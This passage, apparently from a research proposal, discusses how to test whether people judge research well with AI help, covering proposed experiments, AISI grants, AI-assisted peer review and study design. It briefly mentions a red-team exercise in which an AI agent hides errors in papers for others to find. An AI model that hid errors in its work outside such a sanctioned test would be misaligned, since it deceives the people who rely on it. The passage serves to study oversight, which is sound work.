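Several projects come close to a direct test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts work with AI agents on research problems that others have already solved, while varying how the teams are organised. They also propose an exercise in which one side has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and the other side looks for them with an assistant's help. This exercise would test how well people combine findings, which an experiment on single proposals can't do.

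AISI's agenda includes studying whether people ignore an AI assistant or follow it uncritically, and which questions to a stronger model best reveal whether its answers are right. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants from a £27 million fund, some of them in cognitive science, but none of the three projects it describes in detail tests assisted research judgment. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A 2026 Manifund project, *Human AI complementarity for identifying harm*, studies how to combine people and AI systems, but its subject is harmful conversations.

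Studies of assisted reviewing vary widely in size. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people each rated one conference submission from the same AI-written critique. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a conference that produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. A conference that large could randomly choose which reviewers see the AI review before giving their scores. It would have far more judgments than the experiment needs, but would still have to add papers with planted flaws or known results to find out whose judgments were right.

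Difficulties in earlier studies can inform the design. Recchia and colleagues planned a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between people and between questions, but some of the models did not fit properly. Each person had answered only four questions, which left little information for separating the two kinds of difference. Baig and colleagues recommend recording confidence, letting experts discuss their disagreements, and giving them proposals from their own narrow specialties.

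AISI also asks for small trial experiments to improve the design of larger ones. Here the trial should first test whether experts judge the chosen artifacts better than unaided juniors do, since the experts who tried to pick winning methods for Wen and colleagues did no better than chance. With the correlations assumed above, ten juniors and ten experts, each judging 20 artifacts, would be enough to detect a gap between 55% and 75%. That would take about 200 hours, and if no gap appeared, the experimenters could choose different artifacts before recruiting anyone else.
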